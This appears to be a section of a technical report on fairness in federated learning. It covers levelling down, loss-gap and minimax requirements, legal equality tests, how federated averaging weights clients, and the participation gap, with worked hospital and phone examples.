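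This is only partly a case of levelling down. Five of the eight points end up farther away, but the other three end up nearer, and those three were among the five that started at the largest distance. Whether the worst served gain depends on how many points that group includes. The mean distance of the two farthest points rises from 1.00 to 1.03, while the mean of the four farthest falls from 1.00 to 0.98. A floor for the worst-served quarter of clients therefore rules out the move, while a floor for the worst-served half favours it.

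No other centre shrinks the gap without increasing the distance to some point, because (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are 2 apart and any centre other than their midpoint is more than 1 from at least one of them. But if the farthest distance may rise by one per cent, to 1.01, the centre can move straight down to about (0, −0.14). The gap then falls to 0.37, and the distance to the nearest point rises from 0.50 to 0.64.

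### Why a heavier penalty on the gap raises both losses

The eight points could be a special case, so it helps to look at the general objective that Nakakita and colleagues use for training. Let $W(w)$ be the mean loss of the worst-served fraction of clients under model $w$, and $B(w)$ the mean loss of the best-served fraction. They minimise

$$W(w)-\varphi\,B(w),\qquad 0\le\varphi<1.$$

Setting $\varphi=0$ gives minimax training for the worst-served fraction of clients. With a larger $\varphi$, the objective also improves when the best-served clients' loss rises, because it penalises the distance between $W$ and $B$.

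Take three candidate models:

| Model | $W$ | $B$ | $W/B$ | $W-0.5B$ | $W-0.9B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Q | 0.52 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| R | 0.60 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

P has the lowest value at $\varphi=0$, Q at 0.5 and R at 0.9. Moving from P to Q, or from Q to R, improves the ratio but makes both the worst-served and the best-served clients worse off.

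This happens for any set of models. Let $w$ be the best model for some $\varphi$, and $w'$ the best for a larger $\varphi'$, with $W, B$ and $W', B'$ their losses. Each model is at least as good as the other by its own objective:

$$W-\varphi B\le W'-\varphi B',\qquad W'-\varphi' B'\le W-\varphi' B.$$

Add the two inequalities and cancel $W+W'$ from both sides. What remains is $(\varphi'-\varphi)B\le(\varphi'-\varphi)B'$, so $B\le B'$, and the best-served loss cannot fall. Put this into the first inequality:

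$$W\le W'-\varphi(B'-B)\le W'.$$

The worst-served loss cannot fall either. The second inequality, rearranged, limits how much it can rise:

$$W'-W\le\varphi'(B'-B)\le B'-B.$$

The worst-served clients therefore lose at most $\varphi'$ times as much as the best-served, and the difference $W-B$ does not grow. Since $W$ does not shrink, $(W-B)/W$ does not grow. That quantity equals $1-B/W$, so the ratio $W/B$ cannot rise. (The last step needs $B$ above zero and $W$ at least as large as $B$.)

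Nakakita and colleagues present the falling ratio as the benefit of their method, and the guarantee holds. But their proof also shows that $W$ does not fall, so the ratio can fall only if $B$ rises. Among exact solutions of this objective, every improvement in relative fairness therefore makes the best-served clients worse off, and the worst-served clients never gain.

This result compares solutions of the objective with one another, starting from the minimax model, which has the lowest possible $W$. A model with $\varphi$ above zero can still be better for the worst-served clients than a model trained for the lowest average loss. In the example of the majority and the minority, the model with no gap served the minority slightly better than the model with the best average, but the minimax model helped the minority more and harmed the majority less. Real training also stops short of the exact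 minimum, so experiments can turn out better for the worst-served clients than the theory suggests.

### Whether clients' losses are comparable

So far we have treated a client with a loss of 0.60 as worse served than one with a loss of 0.30. That may be wrong if the first client's outcomes are harder to predict. For example, one hospital may mostly treat patients with a single well-understood illness, while another takes unclear cases referred by other hospitals. The difference between their losses then partly reflects how hard their patients' outcomes are to predict.

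Erraji and colleagues show how much damage exact equality can do in this situation. As before, $F_k^{*}$ is client $k$'s own best loss, with the same kind of model as the shared one. If all clients have the same loss $c$ under a shared model, then $c$ is at least $F_k^{*}$ for every client, because no shared model can beat a client's own best on that client's data. So $c$ is at least the highest of the $F_k^{*}$:

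$$F_k(w)=c\ \text{ for all }k\quad\Longrightarrow\quad c\ge\max_{j}F_j^{*}.$$

If one hospital's best loss is 0.55 and another's is 0.10, requiring equal losses raises the second's loss to at least 0.55. The first hospital still does no better than it could alone.

A minimax floor can be a poor choice for the same two hospitals. Suppose one model gives them losses of 0.550 and 0.50, and another gives 0.551 and 0.10. The minimax aim selects the first model, which lowers the first hospital's loss by 0.001 but raises the second's by 0.40. In a two-client example, Erraji and colleagues trained a model with a minimax algorithm, and the model favoured the client with noisier data and served the other poorly.

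The loss gap corrects for this by subtracting each client's own best loss. At losses of 0.60 and 0.15, the two hospitals have the same loss gap, 0.05, so limiting the differences between loss gaps no longer requires raising the second hospital's loss to 0.55. If all clients have the same best loss, this is the same as limiting the differences between their losses. A severe enough penalty on differences in loss gaps can still level down, as Erraji and colleagues found in their experiments.

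A floor can also be set using loss gaps. If the gap is the shared model's loss on a hospital's held-out records minus the loss of a model the hospital trained alone, a negative gap means that the hospital gained from joining. Requiring that no hospital's gap exceed zero guarantees that none does worse than it would alone. The hospital in Luziânia, where the shared model ranked patients less well than the local one, would have had good reason to ask for a similar requirement.

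But subtracting $F_k^{*}$ can also hide an injustice. A subgroup's best loss is sometimes high because its data are bad, and the data may be bad because the subgroup was poorly served in the past. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention pulse oximeters, which overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin and delayed their treatment for COVID-19. A hospital with many such patients could have a high $F_k^{*}$ partly because its measurements are wrong. The subtraction would count the resulting errors as unavoidable, although better devices would remove some of them. The loss gap is the right quantity for judging whether a model treats a client unfairly given the existing data, but it gives little information about whether the client's patients get adequate predictions. A limit on loss gaps therefore needs to be paired with a threshold on the loss itself.

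### What legal tests require

The best-known numerical test in anti-discrimination law is a ratio. The US *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) include a four-fifths rule of thumb for hiring and promotion. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. For example, an employer that selects 60 per cent of male applicants and 45 per cent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.75 and fails the test. It could pass by raising the women's rate to 48 per cent, but it could also pass by lowering the men's rate to 56 per cent, which would help no women unless the number of jobs is fixed.

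The guideline concerns who gets selected, and applying its threshold to accuracy makes little sense. The first model in the earlier example has an accuracy ratio of 0.78 / 0.95 = 0.82, so it would pass, even though its error rate is more than four times as high for the minority.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires disclosure. Under Article 13, providers of high-risk systems must give the organisations that use them instructions that state, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific persons or groups on which it is intended to be used. The article sets neither a minimum performance nor a maximum gap, so a provider can comply while reporting poor performance for a group. A developer has to check separately how far authorities apply either of these two texts today.

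Courts have often accepted levelling down as a remedy for unequal treatment. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), described by Mittelstadt and colleagues, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools instead of opening them to Black residents, and the US Supreme Court let the closure stand. In *Griffin v. Prince Edward County* (1964), a school district had closed its public schools after an order to desegregate, while white children went to private schools that received public money. The court ruled against the county because of that money, not because of the closures. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, US law leans towards formal equality, which can be satisfied by treating everyone equally badly. EU law aims more at improving the position of disadvantaged groups, and whether it permits levelling down is more complicated.

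These cases show that a developer may be able to meet a requirement copied from equality law by making the service worse, though none of them concerns model accuracy.

### A decision procedure

The following questions, taken in order, lead to a requirement for most shared models.

1. **Who are the subgroups?** A requirement for each hospital may not protect patients over 80. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, prove that minimax training across clients amounts to minimax training across demographic groups with a restricted choice of weights. If older patients make up a fifth of every hospital's records, they make up a fifth of any weighted mix of hospitals, and no choice of hospital weights can give them priority. The two aims are sure to coincide if, for each group, some client has only members of that group. If there is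 no such client, the requirement should name the demographic groups directly.

2. **Does better service for one subgroup take something from another?** If the model's outputs decide who gets a limited number of beds, jobs or loans, the requirement needs a limit on the gap in whatever rate determines the shares. If there is enough for everyone, it should begin with a floor.

3. **Could every subgroup reach a similar loss?** If not, each needs its own threshold, or a limit on its loss gap together with a threshold on its loss. Someone should also find out *why* a subgroup's best loss is high, in case better measurements would lower it.

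4. **Is there a level of performance that counts as good enough for the intended use?** If doctors or users can name one, it should be the threshold. If nobody can, the minimax aim is the alternative.

5. **Is the remaining gap still a concern?** Then the requirement can add a second stage, which reduces the gap only where no subgroup loses.

The second stage combines absolute and relative fairness. The developer first finds a reference model $w_0$ that meets the floor, then chooses the model with the smallest gap among those with $F_g(w)\le F_g(w_0)$ for every subgroup $g$. No subgroup does worse than under $w_0$, so levelling down cannot occur. Papadaki and colleagues have a similar goal. They seek the best result for the worst-served group without unnecessary harm to the others. Their method keeps every group's training weight above a small positive number, since results for a group with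 zero weight could get worse without affecting the objective.

This rule sometimes cannot narrow the gap at all. Suppose the reference model already has the lowest average loss of all the models that meet the floor, where the average gives some weight to every subgroup. A model that is no worse for any subgroup also meets the floor, so its average loss cannot be lower than the reference model's. Each subgroup's loss must then be the same as under the reference model, and so must the gap. The same happened with the eight points, where every move from (0, 0) harmed at least one subgroup.

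The second stage can only help if the reference model leaves room for improvement, as may be true of the model in use now, a minimax model that ties with others, or a network whose training stopped early. Otherwise, the developer can openly accept a small amount of levelling down within a stated tolerance, such as a rise of at most 0.01 in any subgroup's loss. The other option is to make better models possible by collecting more records from the worst-served subgroup or measuring something more informative about its members. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend looking for improvements of this kind outside the model, because the usual fairness methods take the existing data as given. In federated training, collecting more records often means persuading more clients from the worst-served subgroup to take part.

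The ten hospitals with losses between 0.30 and 0.90 might start with a floor, because each uses the model for decisions about its own patients and they don't compete. Doctors judge that a loss above 0.80 makes the predictions unsafe to use. The hospital at 0.90 fails, and the lowest loss this kind of model can reach on its present data is 0.85, so no shared model of the same kind can meet the threshold there. Minimax training could lower its loss to 0.85 at best, and might greatly increase the losses of the other nine. The sensible course is to keep the model out of use at that hospital while staff there look for better measurements, and to hold the other nine to the threshold, which they already meet. Their losses range from 0.30 to 0.70, and the report should include this gap of 0.40 as a reason to investigate the hospital at 0.70. The gap should not be narrowed by raising the lowest loss.

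## Why the average loss favours the majority

Minimising the average loss can leave one client much worse served than another, even when data are unlimited, every client takes part and training finds the exact minimum. Mohri and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to work through by hand. Federated averaging adds further causes of this gap and rules out some remedies that would be available if all the data were in one place.

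### Two clients with the same inputs

In hospital terms, the example looks like this. Two hospitals use a model to predict survival, and all their patients have identical measurements. Every patient at the first hospital survives (label 1). At the second, which has no intensive care unit, half survive and half die (label 0). Nothing in the inputs distinguishes the patients, so the whole model comes down to one number, the probability $p$ that it assigns to survival. The two losses, in natural logarithms, are

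$$F_1(p)=-\ln p,\qquad F_2(p)=-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p).$$

The first hospital does best at $p=1$, with a loss of 0. The second does best at $p=1/2$, with a loss of 0.69. If the second hospital holds a share $s$ of all the records, the average loss is

$$F(p)=(1-s)F_1(p)+sF_2(p)=-\left(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)\ln p-\tfrac{s}{2}\ln(1-p).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p=1-s/2$, the proportion of survivors among all patients. With equal shares, $p$ is 3/4 and the losses are $\ln(4/3)=0.29$ and $\ln(4/\sqrt3)=0.84$. A different $p$ would lower the higher loss by 0.14, but more records would not help because the calculation already uses the true proportions rather than a sample.

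Equal shares don't yet make a majority, and the first hospital arguably has more to complain about. Its loss is 0.29 above its own best, while the second hospital's is only 0.14 above. That changes as the second hospital's share falls:

| Second hospital's share | $p$ | First hospital's loss | Second hospital's loss | Second hospital's loss gap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
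| 25% | 0.875 | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.52 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 1% | 0.995 | 0.01 | 2.65 | 1.96 | 0.03 |

If the hospitals hold equal shares of 1,000 records, 750 patients survived and 250 died. At $p=0.75$, raising $p$ by 0.01 lowers the loss on each survivor by about 0.013 and raises it on each patient who died by about 0.04. Both totals come to 10, so a small change in $p$ would not lower the overall loss. If the second hospital holds only a tenth of the records, there are 950 survivors and 50 deaths. The same increase in $p$ now lowers the total loss on survivors by 12.7 and raises the total loss on deaths by 2, so training keeps raising $p$. It stops at 0.95, where a further increase adds 19 times as much loss per death as it removes per survivor, because there are 19 survivors for every death. The minority's loss per record rises until it is steep enough to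 offset the small number of records.

The average loss falls from 0.56 to 0.03 down the table, while the second hospital's loss triples. Someone who looks only at the average would think the model was improving.

The conflict depends on the two hospitals having the same inputs. If the records showed which hospital had an intensive care unit, a flexible model could predict 1 at the first hospital and 1/2 at the second, and minimising the average loss would give each hospital its own best loss whatever their shares. With unlimited data, a small share therefore hurts a client only where clients need different predictions for the same inputs or where the model is too simple to fit them all. Real data are limited, so a small client also has fewer records from which the model can learn patterns found only at that client.

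### What federated averaging adds

The server chooses the share $s$. Under the usual weights, it is a client's share of the records, which depends on things like how many tests a hospital orders or how much someone types. Equal weights are no more neutral, since they favour the most common kind of device, as Li and colleagues point out. If the eight small hospitals in the earlier group of ten resemble one another, equal weights give them 80 per cent of the influence and make the largest hospital, with 40 per cent of the records, the minority.

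Local training then changes the weights without anyone having chosen to, because clients with more data take more local steps. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, show what this does to the result. If client $k$ has weight $p_k$ and takes $\tau_k$ local steps, federated averaging with a small learning rate settles at a minimum of a different average, in which the weights are

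$$\tilde p_k=\frac{p_k\tau_k}{\sum_j p_j\tau_j}.$$

Both factors, $p_k=n_k/n$ and $\tau_k=En_k/B$, are proportional to $n_k$, so a client's influence grows with the square of its number of records. Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) describe the same effect in *FedShuffle* as a second weighting by sample size on top of the intended one.

For the ten hospitals, with 4,000, 2,000 and eight times 500 records, the effect is large:

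| | Share of records | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest hospital | 40% | 73% |
| Second hospital | 20% | 18% |
| Eight small hospitals together | 40% | 9% |

In the two-hospital example, the extra steps would reduce the effective weight of a hospital with a tenth of the records to 1.2 per cent. Its loss would rise from 1.52 to 2.55, and the average loss over all records would rise from 0.20 to 0.26.

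If the server instead has every client train for the same number of minutes, a client's influence depends on its hardware. A hospital with a machine three times as fast takes three times as many steps and gets three times the weight of an equally large hospital with the slower machine.

This distortion has a fairly simple remedy. Wang and colleagues' FedNova divides each client's update by its number of steps before the server averages the updates. Horvath and colleagues instead shrink the step size at clients with more data. *Accelerating Fair Federated Learning* (2023) argues that dividing by the number of steps is not quite enough, because a client whose loss curves sharply may reach its own minimum in a few steps, after which the remaining steps do nothing, while clients with flatter losses are still moving. Even a perfect correction only makes training minimise the average loss the developer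 intended, which would bring the second hospital's loss from 2.55 back to 1.52 but no lower.

Averaging can also go wrong when all clients take the same number of steps, because their copies drift apart before the server combines them. Suppose the model in the example stores its prediction as the log-odds $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as is common, and a round starts at the average-loss solution for a 10 per cent share, $p=0.95$. After many local steps, the first hospital's copy has moved up to $p=0.99$ ($z=4.60$) and the second's down to its own best, $p=0.5$ ($z=0$). The server computes 0.9 × 4.60 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.14, which corresponds to $p=0.984$. The round has moved the model away from the average-loss solution and raised the second hospital's loss from 1.52 to 2.08.

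One experiment suggests that conflicts between client updates harm the worst-served clients most. *CRAFT* (2026) changes the server's averaging step to resolve these conflicts. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that researchers usually split by writer, it raised accuracy over the next-best method by 4.2 per cent for the best-served tenth of clients and by 16.2 per cent for the worst-served tenth. On a harder image task, plain federated averaging gave most clients similar accuracies, but only because most were near zero.

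### How large the disparities are in practice

Many published experiments create artificial clients by distributing images so that most clients hold only one or two kinds, which produces very large disparities. In one such setting, *FedPCD* (2026) reports that its own method has an average accuracy of 71.9 per cent, but only 52.9 per cent for the worst-served tenth of clients. In its hardest setting, the worst-served tenth stay below 8 per cent under every method it compares. Hospitals that all predict the same outcome conflict much less than these artificial clients, so these figures are a poor guide to what a hospital group should expect.

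Recent studies with naturally different clients find smaller disparities. Tertulino (2025), in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction*, treated five care units in a US hospital database as clients, with 466,351 admissions between them. The best shared model came from FedProx, a variant of federated averaging that penalises local copies for moving far from the shared model. Its AUC was 0.897 on the pooled test records. Broken down by unit, it looked like this:

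| Care unit | Test admissions | Deaths | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Department | 74,216 | 2.29% | 0.902 |
| Medicine/Cardiology | 2,326 | 1.55% | 0.900 |
| Discharge Lounge | 9,834 | 0.32% | 0.876 |
| Medicine | 2,280 | 3.29% | 0.809 |
| Labor & Delivery | 3,952 | 0.03% | not measurable |

The pooled figure is close to the Emergency Department's because that unit supplies most of the test records. Tertulino suggests that the Emergency Department also dominates training, so the model fits Medicine poorly. That may be right, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Medicine/Cardiology is just as small and does as well as the largest unit. Outcomes for Medicine's patients may also be harder to predict, and training a model on that unit alone would help to settle this. Medicine's test set contains only about 75 deaths, so the unit's AUC could easily be off by 0.05.

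*Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026) describes a real deployment at two sites, which trained a shared classifier on blood counts from a hospital in Amsterdam and from British blood donors. Only 2.8 per cent of the hospital's training records were iron deficient, against 19.5 per cent of the donors'. Federated averaging gave an AUC of 0.938 at the hospital and 0.843 for the donors, and each site did slightly better alone, at 0.947 and 0.856. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the size weighting, since the hospital had about 1.4 times as many training records. But the hospital did worse too, which would be unexpected if the average simply favoured it. Averaging two models for rather different tasks seems to me a better explanation than the modest difference in size, though the confidence intervals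 overlap and the data are not enough to settle the question.

The gap between those two sites was 0.095 under the shared model and 0.091 when each site trained alone, so most of it did not come from averaging. Donors with iron deficiency mostly have mild cases, which are harder to detect from a blood count.

Federated averaging sometimes reduces performance very little. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) found that, across three institutions, its AUC was 0.011 to 0.024 lower than that of central training. The drop for a single client can be much larger. At the Brazilian hospital in Luziânia, the shared model was 0.088 worse than the local one.

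Federation by itself need not widen the gap either. *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research* (2026) compared local training at 25 English health-service centres with a federated method that adapts the model to each centre. The range of regional median AUCs narrowed from 0.117 to 0.065, and the centres that had done worst alone gained most. Part of the larger gain at those centres is regression to the mean, because centres whose local scores were low by chance will tend to show large gains. Still, the lowest regional median rose from 0.759 to 0.844, so the range did not narrow through levelling down.

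When clients are small, as phones are, the spread in their accuracy is hard to measure. In an experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, *Prompt Estimation from Prototypes for Federated Prompt Tuning of Vision Transformers* (2025) found that more than 150 clients had fewer than ten test images. The worst client's accuracy was zero for every method, mostly because a model can easily get a handful of images wrong. The paper instead reports accuracy at the 15th percentile of clients.

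### Remedies that need the data in one place

With pooled data, the obvious remedy for a neglected minority is to sample its records more often. In the two-hospital example, sampling the second hospital's records nine times as often would raise its share from 10 to 50 per cent and lower its loss from 1.52 to 0.84. A federated server can get the same effect by raising the hospital's weight, if the subgroup is a single identified hospital. If the subgroup is patients over 80 at ten hospitals, only the hospitals can reweight the records, and they must all record age and agree on the cut-off. On a phone network, the server can't raise the subgroup's weight because it has no way to identify which phones belong to it.

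Resampling within each client also fails when a client has too few deaths to resample. Tertulino had each care unit rebalance its own deaths and survivors before training, but Labor & Delivery had one death in more than 20,000 admissions. Pooling the data would have solved that problem, but rebalancing would still have been a poor choice. The best pooled model used no rebalancing and reached an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.886 for the pooled model with resampling and 0.897 for the federated model. Pooled training beat federated training only without the resampling that the federated clients had used, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from pooling itself.

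Losing the ability to inspect individual errors may matter more. Both sites in the iron study labelled people as deficient if their ferritin, a blood protein that indicates iron stores, was below 15 micrograms per litre. Inflammation raises ferritin whatever the iron stores, and the hospital's patients had more inflammation than the donors. The same cut-off therefore misses more deficient patients at the hospital, and clinicians often use 30 instead. A server that receives 41,601 classifier parameters from each site cannot detect this. Zhang and colleagues recognised the problem because they knew how each site selects people for testing, and they recommend that federated studies describe where the labels come from as well as how common each one is.

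Third, the server lacks group labels. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, note that without them a developer cannot measure the worst group's loss directly, let alone minimise it. Hospitals can often make up for missing labels with totals for each age group, but a keyboard developer usually can't.

### How a badly served minority shrinks

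Hashimoto and colleagues also showed in 2018 that a disparity can grow by itself once users are free to leave. In their model, a group has $\lambda_k$ users in the current round. A fraction $\nu(F_k)$ of them stay, which falls as the group's loss rises, and $b_k$ new users join:

$$\lambda_k^{\text{next}}=\lambda_k\,\nu(F_k)+b_k.$$

The developer then retrains on whoever is left. In this version of the example, the two hospitals become two kinds of phone user with the same labels as before. In each round, 900 users of the first kind and 100 of the second join. The fraction of each kind who stay is $e^{-F_k}$, so everyone stays at a loss of 0 and about half stay at a loss of 0.69.

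| Round | Minority's share of users | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 1.73 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 1.91 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 2.06 | 0.08 |

In every round, one in ten new users still belongs to the minority. Most of them leave, so the training data contain fewer of them and the next model works worse for them. Yet the average loss falls by more than half, partly because the users who would have raised it have left.

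A group can shrink to a small minority even if it starts out as large and as well served as the others. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups each had 1,000 new users per round, and the classifier was about equally accurate for both. Chance left one group with slightly fewer users. Training then moved the decision boundary a little in favour of the other group, which slightly lowered the first group's accuracy, and after 500 rounds hardly any of its users remained. An equal split can be stable if one group's loss barely rises when the other's share grows, or if users tolerate high loss before leaving.

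This result comes from a mathematical model of users leaving, and how far it applies to a real service depends on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the analysis and finds that common fairness rules, applied afresh in each round, can also make a group shrink. Equalising losses keeps the groups' shares stable if users leave because of high loss, but may not help if they leave for another reason, such as how often the system turns them down. For example, a phone user might give up on a keyboard because of its suggestions or because it drains the battery, and capping the loss would only help to keep the first kind of user.

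## The participation gap

The disparities discussed so far arose mostly among clients that take part in training. Most phones never take part, and a hospital may use a model it did not help train. A fairness requirement for everyone the model serves must also include these clients, for whom the model may work less well.

"Participation gap" has two meanings in the literature. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) define it as the difference in expected loss between clients that did not take part in training and clients that did. Nakakita and colleagues use it for a mismatch between the mix of clients in training and the population of interest. This report uses "participation gap" for the difference in loss and "participation bias" for the mismatch.

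Biased selection and a participation gap can each occur without the other. If 300 phones picked at random from ten million train a model, the selection is unbiased, but the model may still fit those 300 owners' habits better than other people's. A training group might include far too many city hospitals, but there would be no gap if the model worked equally well at rural ones.

### Measuring the gap with a three-way split

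Yuan and colleagues treat clients as random draws from a population $\mathcal{P}$ of possible clients. Let $K$ clients take part, let $F_k(w)$ be client $k$'s mean loss on its training examples, and let $L_k(w)$ be its expected loss on fresh data of its own. If all clients count equally, three averages matter:

$$F_{\text{train}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_k(w),\qquad F_{\text{part}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k(w),\qquad F_{\text{absent}}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[L_c(w)\right].$$

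The last is an average over the whole population, which is nearly the same as the absent clients' loss when few clients take part. Two gaps follow:

$$\text{out-of-sample gap}=F_{\text{part}}-F_{\text{train}},\qquad \text{participation gap}=F_{\text{absent}}-F_{\text{part}}.$$

The out-of-sample gap is the ordinary cost of moving from training examples to new ones. To estimate both gaps, a developer splits the data three ways. With 100 phones that hold 50 examples each, the steps are:

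1. Hold out 20 phones entirely. Their 1,000 examples stand for absent clients.
2. On each of the other 80 phones, hold out 10 of the 50 examples, which makes 800.
3. Train on the remaining 3,200 examples.
4. Compute the loss on each of the three blocks and subtract.

Yuan and colleagues noted that earlier studies held out either whole clients or part of each client's data, but not both. Holding out only whole clients can't separate the two gaps, and holding out only part of each client's data leaves no absent clients to measure.

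They applied the split to six tasks. Two use handwriting from EMNIST, with either ten digits or 62 digits and letters. Two use the small photographs of CIFAR, in 10 or 100 classes. The last two predict the next character in Shakespeare and the next word in posts on the programming site Stack Overflow. The accuracies after federated training, in per cent, were:

| Task | Participants' training data | Participants' held-out data | Absent clients | Participation gap (points) |
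|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST-10 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| EMNIST-62 | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 |

Absent clients had lower accuracy in every task, but the gap was small on the text task, the closest match to a phone keyboard. The CIFAR-100 figure is based on only 20 absent clients, so a different sample could have changed it noticeably.

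The participation gap is caused by heterogeneity in clients' data, not by federated averaging. If every client had the same data distribution, the gap would be zero, whichever clients trained. When Yuan and colleagues trained centrally on the participants' pooled data, there was still a gap of 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on EMNIST-62.

### The worst-served absent clients

Whether a model meets a performance floor depends on its worst-served clients, and the average gap between participating and absent clients gives little information about them. On the digits task, accuracy at the 5th percentile of clients was 100 per cent among participants and 91.7 per cent among absent clients. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the distribution of accuracy tends to have a longer lower tail among absent clients.

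The evidence for this is weaker than the digits result suggests. If the model classifies 11 of a writer's 12 test digits correctly, that writer's accuracy is 91.7 per cent, so the difference may be a single misclassified digit. At the 5th percentile, absent clients were 2.0 points lower on EMNIST-62, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 0.1 on Stack Overflow. On CIFAR-100 the gap was larger higher up the distribution, at 3.5 points for the median client and 4.4 at the 75th percentile. A developer therefore has to measure absent clients' low-end accuracy, because subtracting the average gap from the participants' low-end accuracy doesn't give a reliable estimate.

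### More participants, and more varied ones

As Yuan and colleagues added participants, accuracy for absent clients rose steadily and the gap tended to shrink. More participants also meant more data, so they ran a second experiment on the digits with the total amount of data fixed. The groups ranged from 5 per cent of the writers contributing 128 examples each to 80 per cent contributing 8 each. The 80 per cent group produced a better model than the 5 per cent group for both absent clients and participants. This result favours training a keyboard model on a little data from many phones. It also suggests that a new hospital's records may be more useful than the same number of extra records from a current member.

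The way researchers create artificial clients determines whether they see a participation gap. The usual method gives each client its own mix of labels, for example mostly sixes and nines, then draws images with those labels at random from the pooled data. Yuan and colleagues split EMNIST this way and found almost no gap, although the clients' label mixes differed more than those of real writers. The gap nearly disappears because this method spreads every handwriting style across all the clients, so absent clients have no styles that the participants lack.

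They then built a split that keeps similar images together. A pretrained network converts images to numerical features, an algorithm groups similar images within each label, and a matching step combines compatible groups from different labels into one client. The gap reappeared on both CIFAR datasets. Their CIFAR figures in the table come from this artificial split, so they show that such a gap can arise, but the natural EMNIST split is better evidence of its size. An experiment that gives each client only one or two kinds of image can show large disparities among participants without indicating how well the model works for absent clients.

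### Guarantees for clients drawn at random

These measurements date from 2021 and used small networks. Later theory gives limits on the gap that don't depend on a particular dataset. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (Wang, Long and Mao, 2025) considers a setup where clients are drawn in pairs and a coin toss decides which member of each pair trains. If the finished model gave no information about the results of the tosses, it would on average serve both members of a pair equally well, and the participation gap would be zero. The more the model reveals about who took part, the larger the gap can be.

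Differential privacy, the formal guarantee behind the noise in Gboard's training, limits what a model reveals. A smaller value of its parameter $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. For losses between 0 and 1, their results combine to

$$\left|\text{participation gap}\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\min\{\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\}}{K}}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$ the bound is $\sqrt{2/K}$. This is 0.004 with 100,000 participating phones, but 0.45 with ten hospitals, which is too loose to be useful when losses range from 0 to 1. The bound also applies only to the average over clients, so a small group of absent clients could have a very high loss without violating it.

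Clients often come in clusters, such as phones within regions. Filatrella, Thobaben and Skoglund (2026), in *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning*, extend the analysis to data drawn in layers and find that the top layer matters most. A simple case shows why. Suppose the model is a single number, the average of all the data, and regions, phones within a region and messages within a phone each vary with variance 1. With 5 regions, 1,000 phones in each and 100 messages per phone, the variance of the estimate is

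$$\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{5{,}000}+\frac{1}{500{,}000}\approx 0.2.$$

Ten times as many phones in the same five regions would leave it at 0.2, but spreading the original 5,000 phones over 50 regions would lower it to 0.02.

Both analyses assume that the participants, or the regions they come from, are an independent random sample of the population the model serves. This is often false in real systems.

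### When participants differ from the people served

Developers choose which clients can train, partly for good reasons. *FLINT* (2023) describes a platform for federated learning in production, whose eligibility criteria include device model, operating system, battery level, Wi-Fi connection, and account attributes such as age and reputation. *Better Methods and Theory for Federated Learning* (2022) notes that training often excludes cheaper phones because they lack the memory, and that a phone's capability may reflect its owner's social and economic position. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) identifies location, activity patterns and local dataset size as further criteria that can introduce bias.

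Mohri and colleagues give an example in which the server mostly reaches expensive phones. Technical users, such as software engineers, own 70 per cent of expensive phones but only 5 per cent of other phones. If nine in ten participating phones are expensive, technical users make up 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 5 = 63.5 per cent of the training population. If only two in ten of all phones in use are expensive, technical users make up 18 per cent of the people served. Even a model that fits its participants perfectly would therefore be fitted to a different population from the one it serves.

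To see the effect on a fairness requirement, suppose a model is right 95 per cent of the time for everyone in one group and 75 per cent of the time for everyone in another. Suppose also that the first group makes up 90 per cent of participants but only half of the people served.

| Measure | Participants (90/10) | People served (50/50) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Second group's accuracy | 0.75 | 0.75 |
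| Difference between the groups | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation across clients | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy of the worst-served fifth | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Error rate of the worst-served fifth divided by that of the best-served fifth | 3 | 5 |

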